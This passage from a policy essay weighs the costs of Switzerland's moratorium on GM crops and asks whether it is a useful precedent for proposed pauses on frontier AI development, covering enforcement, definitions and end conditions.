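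The ban also kept a choice open, because Switzerland can still allow GM crops later, while a country that already grows them widely would find it hard to go back. In the United States, GM varieties have almost completely taken over and coexistence depends on self-regulation, according to a factsheet by gentechfrei.ch (2025). How much the open choice is worth depends on how difficult it is to keep GM and non-GM crops apart. In *Koexistenz Herausforderung kleinräumige Schweiz* (2025), gentechfrei.ch argues that coexistence is hardly workable on small Swiss fields because pollen travels for kilometres. Agroscope's *Coexistence of GM with nonGM crops* (2005) had concluded, seven months before the vote, that coexistence was possible if farmers took precautions and made agreements with one another. The brochure gives the example of Swiss farmers already keeping feed maize and sweetcorn apart. Agroscope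 and NFP 59 have the better evidence, but a farmer who sells organic food has more to lose from a small mistake than their averages suggest.

### What happened to plant research?

The moratorium exempts research, and in its first years it brought in public money for research, because the government commissioned the research programme NFP 59 in response to the vote. But the field trials were expensive. On 13 June 2008, masked intruders broke into the Reckenholz site and cut down much of the wheat with sickles. Vandals attacked the Pully site in each of the next two years. The programme received another 3 million francs for security, equal to a quarter of its original budget. For every franc that researchers spent on the science, they and the authorities spent another 1.26 francs on security, permits and biosafety. One scientist said in Swissinfo's *Swiss studies glean fresh data on GM wheat*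 that without more support, field research would be "impossible for individual research teams".

These costs came from vandals and from the permit rules in the Gene Technology Act, which would have applied anyway, rather than directly from the moratorium. Parliament later agreed to fund a permanent protected site, planned for 2014, so that each project would no longer need its own fences and guards.

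The moratorium's effect on industry is harder to judge. Syngenta moved its plant biotechnology research to the United States in 2004, a year before the vote, so the moratorium cannot have caused the move. The German company BASF did the same in 2012 and stopped developing GM crops for Europe. NFP 59 attributed these moves to public hostility and the high cost of meeting safety requirements across Europe. A ban in one small country cannot have added much to either, though it gave companies no reason to stay.

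The greater loss may be crops that address Swiss problems. Researchers at ETH Zurich, a federal university, put genes from wild apples into the Gala variety to protect it from fire blight, a bacterial disease that growers were fighting with the antibiotic streptomycin. Other breeders were using genes from wild potatoes against late blight, which destroys up to 20% of the harvest in some places. Organic farmers have no good defence against it. But in the second team's model, potatoes resistant to blight and other pests raised profits only on organic farms, where the rules forbid GMOs.

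### Would Switzerland have grown GM crops without the ban?

Without the moratorium, Swiss farmers would probably not have grown many GM crops, judging by the rest of Europe. In 2012 the EU allowed farmers to grow only two, an insect-resistant maize and a potato for industrial starch. According to the brochure, Spain was the one exception to European scepticism, with GM varieties on 30% of its maize area. Switzerland's neighbours shared that scepticism, even though the moratorium did not apply to them. The EU has since let its members ban particular GM crops.

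The estimate above looks too high because the herbicide-tolerant crops that produced all the gains were not available to farmers in the EU. If Switzerland had followed EU approvals, its farmers could have planted the insect-resistant maize, which lost 86 francs per hectare in the model. The most realistic estimate of the income farmers gave up in the moratorium's first years is therefore close to zero.

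The ban also did not slow the technology elsewhere. The area planted with GM crops worldwide grew by about 12 million hectares in 2011, to 160 million, and reached 170 million in 2012. The 100,000 Swiss hectares assumed above would have added 0.06% to the 2012 total and are less than a hundredth of the 2011 increase.

### Did the Swiss ban GM crops because they were cheap to forgo?

Other Swiss votes give this explanation some support. In 1998, two thirds of voters rejected an initiative that would have banned all research on transgenic animals and the patenting of transgenic organisms, after scientists and pharmaceutical companies campaigned hard against it. In 2005, voters accepted a ban that exempted research and medicine. The Swiss have also grown used to gene technology where they can see its benefits. When the brochure was published, more than 500 medicines made with gene technology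 were on the Swiss market.

The 1998 initiative was also broader than the moratorium and had no five-year limit, so the threat to medicine may not explain the whole difference. But that explanation fits the 2005 survey, in which opponents of the moratorium worried mostly about research, not farming.

Nuclear power is a harder test of whether the Swiss will give up a technology, because electricity is plainly valuable. Voters rejected an initiative against further nuclear plants in 1984, but in 2017 they approved a phase-out that banned new ones. The 2017 vote is only limited evidence that the Swiss will give up something valuable, because the ban applied to plants that had not been built and voters would feel most of the loss later.

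Opponents of the nuclear ban then launched an initiative against blackouts, and in June 2026 parliament adopted a counter-proposal that would allow new plants again (News.at, *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf*, 2026). The ban's defenders collected more than 131,800 signatures for a referendum (Le News, *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants*, 2026), which will be held on 28 February 2027 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*). Parliament turned against the nuclear ban within a decade, once enough members worried about the power supply. No comparable worry has arisen about GM crops. If voters keep the nuclear ban anyway, it will look less likely that the GM moratorium has lasted because Switzerland gave up little for it.

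### Did the ban make itself cheap?

The ban may partly explain why its cost has been low. It protected the GM-free market that farmers and retailers built, and breeders had no reason to develop GM varieties for Swiss fields. When the final report came out, Hofmann (2012) noted in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that Switzerland still lacked GM plants suitable for growing there. Economists who estimate the value of GM crops in a country that bans them can therefore count only varieties bred for other places.

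The lack of growers also keeps up the cost of separating GM from conventional crops. A farmer whose neighbour grows GM crops can leave less distance between fields, which costs less. In the Zurich survey, farmers were much more willing to consider GM crops if they expected their neighbours to plant them. Grouping GM fields in zones would have lowered the cost for everyone, as it has in parts of Portugal, but parliament rejected the zones in 2017.

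Still, from the start, Switzerland lost little because of the ban, as no company had applied to sell a GM crop and Syngenta had already moved its research. The loss was small partly because Switzerland's neighbours were giving up GM crops too. Breeders look at the European market as a whole, so the objection is stronger against Europe's restrictions taken together than against the Swiss ban alone.

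That is now changing for gene editing. From July 2028, EU law will treat many edited plants like conventional ones, so breeders will have a large neighbouring market for varieties that could also suit Swiss farms. If Switzerland treated those plants the same way, growers would avoid the cost of coexistence, the largest expense in the maize table. The government's draft law does not go that far.

NFP 59 reported that genetic methods could move a resistance gene from a wild apple into an established variety in about five years, compared with up to twenty for ordinary breeding. Fruit growers could gain more from this than maize growers would have from herbicide tolerance, though so far the benefits are mostly forecasts. Nicod said in 2012 that farmers would keep an open mind if the technology solved a real problem for them. His association now wants a workable route to approval for edited crops,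 which suggests that it expects the losses from waiting to grow.

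## How far does the case carry over to a pause on AI?

Swiss farmers lost little from the moratorium, and hardly anyone expects the losses from a pause on AI to be that small. But people who want to slow AI disagree about what to pause and for how long, and the Swiss ban resembles some of their proposals much more than others.

### What the proposals ask for

The broadest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They would lift the prohibition only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and only with "strong public buy-in", according to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the statement.

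In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked for much less in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. He points out that it was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

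Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants to slow down now, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside companies and let the government block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention.

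Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this wait is a step in the right direction but far too short. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed.

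Only Lifland's pause and the prohibition on superintelligence are AI moratoria in the same sense as the Swiss one. Amodei's waiting period briefly halts one use of each new model.

### Past restraint as an argument

Advocates of slowing AI often hear that nobody holds back a valuable technology for long. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) replied with a list of technologies that people had slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and "genetic modification of foods". The list also includes a less flattering case, in which US regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Grace's point is that restraint is common, whether or not it is wise.

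A list like this can miss cases of restraint, because historians easily overlook technologies that nobody built. It can also wrongly include technologies that hardly anyone wanted. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tries to exclude such technologies from its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of the harm to others.

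AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists "GMOs, in some countries" as a plausible case that the group has not investigated. The group has investigated three others: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It estimates the value forgone on nuclear power at one to ten billion dollars a year. The Swiss ban would probably not qualify, because farmers gave up little and many supported the ban to protect their own sales.

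Nobody seems to have applied the Swiss ban to AI. The closest comparison is *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 essay about the protests that led to the EU's de facto moratorium on new GMO approvals. It draws on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. The protesters overcame a rich industry within a few years, helped by events logically unrelated to GM food, such as mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. The essay concludes that AI protesters could also shift opinion but would struggle to win a pause soon, mainly because they had few political allies. That obstacle looks smaller now that heads of AI companies talk openly about slowing down. Another essay that looks to GMOs is Stanford's *Genetically Modified Organisms*, subtitled "a precautionary tale for AI governance".

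### What would a copy of the Swiss law do?

Suppose parliament passed an AI law modeled on the moratorium, which bans commercial growing but exempts research and imported food. For five years, no firm in Switzerland could run advanced AI systems commercially, but researchers could study them with a permit and anyone could buy AI services from abroad. A Zurich bank could not run its own model to decide who gets a loan, but it could send the applications to an American company that runs one.

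The table applies this law to a harm from everyday use and to the main risks listed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

| Harm | Would the law reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Unfair or mistaken decisions by AI that Swiss firms run | Yes, unless the firms buy the same decisions from abroad |
| Economic disruption, such as job losses | Slightly, because foreign AI services would still compete with Swiss workers |
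| Cyberattacks and bioterrorism with the help of AI | Hardly, because attackers can use systems abroad |
| A developer losing control of an AI system | Hardly, because the law exempts research and does not reach foreign developers |

The exemption for imports makes sense for crops because most of the environmental worry is about growing them, and imported crops are grown abroad. But an AI service has much the same effect in Zurich wherever its servers are. Blocking foreign AI services would be difficult. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of VPNs, which can make users appear to be in another country, rose by 400%, according to *Go Mobilize*.

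An AI pause aimed at loss of control would need almost the opposite exemptions. It would restrict the training of stronger models and their use inside AI companies, and could leave existing products on sale. The Swiss have never restricted GM crops in this way, and in 1998 they rejected a ban on part of the research.

The Swiss case is more useful for proposals that restrict releases. Governments can already restrict releases quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with US export controls. A longer ban on releases would at least resemble the Swiss moratorium in keeping a technology off the market while its developers continued to work on it.

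### Who would pay for waiting?

Swiss farmers were among the ban's main supporters, and they bore much of its small cost. The losses from an AI pause would fall on far more people. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, a pause as long as the Swiss one would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. Grace, who is much more sympathetic to slowing AI, acknowledges that delaying the benefits may be fine for future generations, but people alive now could die just before the benefits arrive.

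Voters might still find a pause easier to accept than these stakes suggest. GM foods offered shoppers little, whereas many people use AI every day, so withdrawing it would be unpopular. But as *Go Mobilize* notes, limits on training future models need not take away the systems people already use. Voters would give up improvements they had never seen, and people rarely campaign for those. A pause on development is therefore politically more like the Swiss ban, although the real loss could be enormous. Public support for a pause would thus be poor evidence that little was lost.

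### Does it matter if others carry on?

The Swiss got most of what they wanted from the ban regardless of how many GM crops other countries grew. Foreign GM farming may even have helped, because a GM-free label is worth more when GM food is common.

Switzerland could stop its farmers from growing GM crops without worrying that a rival would use such crops to dominate it. A country that paused AI alone would remain exposed to most of the dangers created elsewhere, and it could also fall behind. "Pacing the Frontier" says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among the labs.

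A pause by one country could still be useful if that country were ahead in AI. *Go Mobilize* argues that the United States could impose a temporary pause alone because of its control over AI hardware. Lifland also wants the US to pause first, partly to convince China that the US is serious. But he thinks a safe slowdown would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. The Swiss could keep renewing their ban because they had no lead to lose, whereas an American pause without an agreement would have to end, or at least loosen, as China caught up.

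### How would inspectors find violations?

GM crops are hard to hide because they stand in open fields for months and inspectors can test them for foreign genes. An AI company that uses an unreleased model to design the next one leaves outsiders much less to find, which is a good reason to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as Amodei proposes.

However, training the most advanced models requires large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Inspectors could therefore monitor computing power even where they could not judge a model's capabilities. Lifland favours caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research, partly because rules based on each model's safety lead to arguments that current science cannot settle.

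Gene editing defeats the tests used to detect genetically modified crops, which shows the risk of relying on one method of detection. Similarly, a cap on computing power will become harder to enforce if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with far fewer chips.

### Can the definition keep up?

Swiss law defines GMOs by how they are made, so breeders could not avoid the ban by switching to gene editing. The ban therefore came to cover plants that some of its supporters now want to allow.

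The reach of a definition based on today's AI models could grow even faster. In 2023, groups such as PauseAI called for a moratorium on models more powerful than GPT-4, one of the strongest then available. By late 2026 that wording would cover nearly every leading model, including many that people use at work. Switzerland is still working on its rules for gene editing, and an AI law updated that slowly would be badly out of date.

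Narrower definitions have their own problems. Amodei's waiting period applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. In estimating the delay, Lifland assumes that the rule would cover all of these improvements, though he calls that assumption generous. A pause limited to "superintelligence" would not affect ordinary products, but developers might discover that they had built a superintelligence only afterward.

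### What should end a pause?

The Swiss ban has an end date but no test for whether it should end, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence sets two tests and no end date. If those tests are applied to GM crops, the case for lifting the ban is strong on safety. The research programme found no special risk to the environment, and *Gentechnikrecht im Wandel*, a policy brief from the University of St. Gallen, describes the finding of no higher risk as increasingly secure.

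In a survey around the time of the fourth extension, though, 73% of respondents rejected GM crops and 79% supported keeping the moratorium, according to *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering*, by VLOG, a German association for GM-free food. The survey came from swiss-food.ch, a platform financed by Syngenta and Bayer, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate opposition. It is better evidence of public opinion than anything the government cited at the time. Under the Statement's rules, the Swiss would therefore have kept their ban.

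Whether a pause that outlasts reassuring evidence is a success or a failure depends on its purpose. economiesuisse's *Gentech-Moratorium* (2025) treats the Swiss ban as a clear failure because it is too cautious, forbidding a technology without clear proof of harm. That is fair if the purpose was to find out whether GM crops were safe. But people may also reject a safe technology because they want a different kind of farming, and by that standard the ban has succeeded.

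Parliament moved from one purpose to the other without asking voters again. This did little damage with crops, but the same move with AI could deny people valuable medicines for years after researchers had answered the safety questions. The pause might also affect the public's view. The US think tank ITIF (2024), which favours biotechnology, argues that the mistaken belief that consumers reject GM food has been both a cause and an effect of restrictive policies. If people took a pause on AI as a sign of danger, a requirement for "strong public buy-in" could prolong it in the same way.

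AI researchers might also find it harder to produce the reassuring evidence. Much of what the Swiss know about growing GM crops comes from countries that grow them, but a worldwide pause on superintelligence would leave no such countries to learn from. Researchers would need to make their case with weaker systems and better theory. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint but argues against giving up technical safety work for it. The Swiss case gives that argument some support, since waiting alone brought parliament little closer to a decision.

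### The best case for the precedent

The Swiss ban had a public mandate, because voters overruled both the government and parliament. This is an advantage over a slowdown designed by AI companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

Many Swiss voters misunderstood the initiative, but no AI pause has even been put to a popular vote. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' polling found 64% agreement with the Statement on Superintelligence and 5% support for the status quo, but respondents had not experienced a campaign against it. Swiss campaigners have launched a popular initiative on AI, but it does not call for a pause. The text published by the Swiss Federal Chancellery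 (2026) would require online platforms and providers of AI-generated content to protect people's fundamental rights.

The end date probably also helped the moratorium pass, because a temporary pause is easier to accept than a permanent ban. It may not help AI campaigners in the same way. An AI company that knows the Swiss moratorium was repeatedly extended has good reason to fight a five-year pause as if it were permanent.

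Because the Swiss moratorium left research legal, universities and drug companies had less to lose from it. An AI pause could exempt safety research, but it could not exempt all research if its purpose was to stop companies from building more dangerous systems. It would therefore face much stronger opponents than the Swiss ban has.

### The best case against it

Switzerland gave up almost nothing through the ban, so critics can object, mostly rightly, that it shows almost nothing about restraint. But Swiss voters did not know how little they would lose. A lobby group warned that the ban would threaten around 40,000 jobs, according to GMWatch's *Development charities favour GM moratorium* (2005). Some yes voters also believed that it endangered Swiss research. Those voters were willing to accept a loss they thought was real, though probably one far smaller than an AI pause might bring.

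The objection that Switzerland was not in a race is harder to answer. Grace's best counterexample is the genetic modification of humans, which countries have barely pursued even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. But no company was earning billions from it, and no government was treating it as urgent. Any long pause on AI seems to require some form of international agreement, and the Swiss case is no help in negotiating one.

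The ban also did not slow GM farming abroad, though some scientists had feared it would. Mark Stitt of the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, thought the vote could influence discussion throughout Europe, as Stafford reported in *New Swiss GM ban*. National restrictions can spread, and in the late 1990s bans by individual European countries helped bring about the EU's de facto moratorium, according to *Go Mobilize*. Those countries could use their EU votes to block new approvals, which Switzerland could not do because it had no vote there. In 2026 the EU loosened its rules on gene editing while the Swiss ban remained in force.
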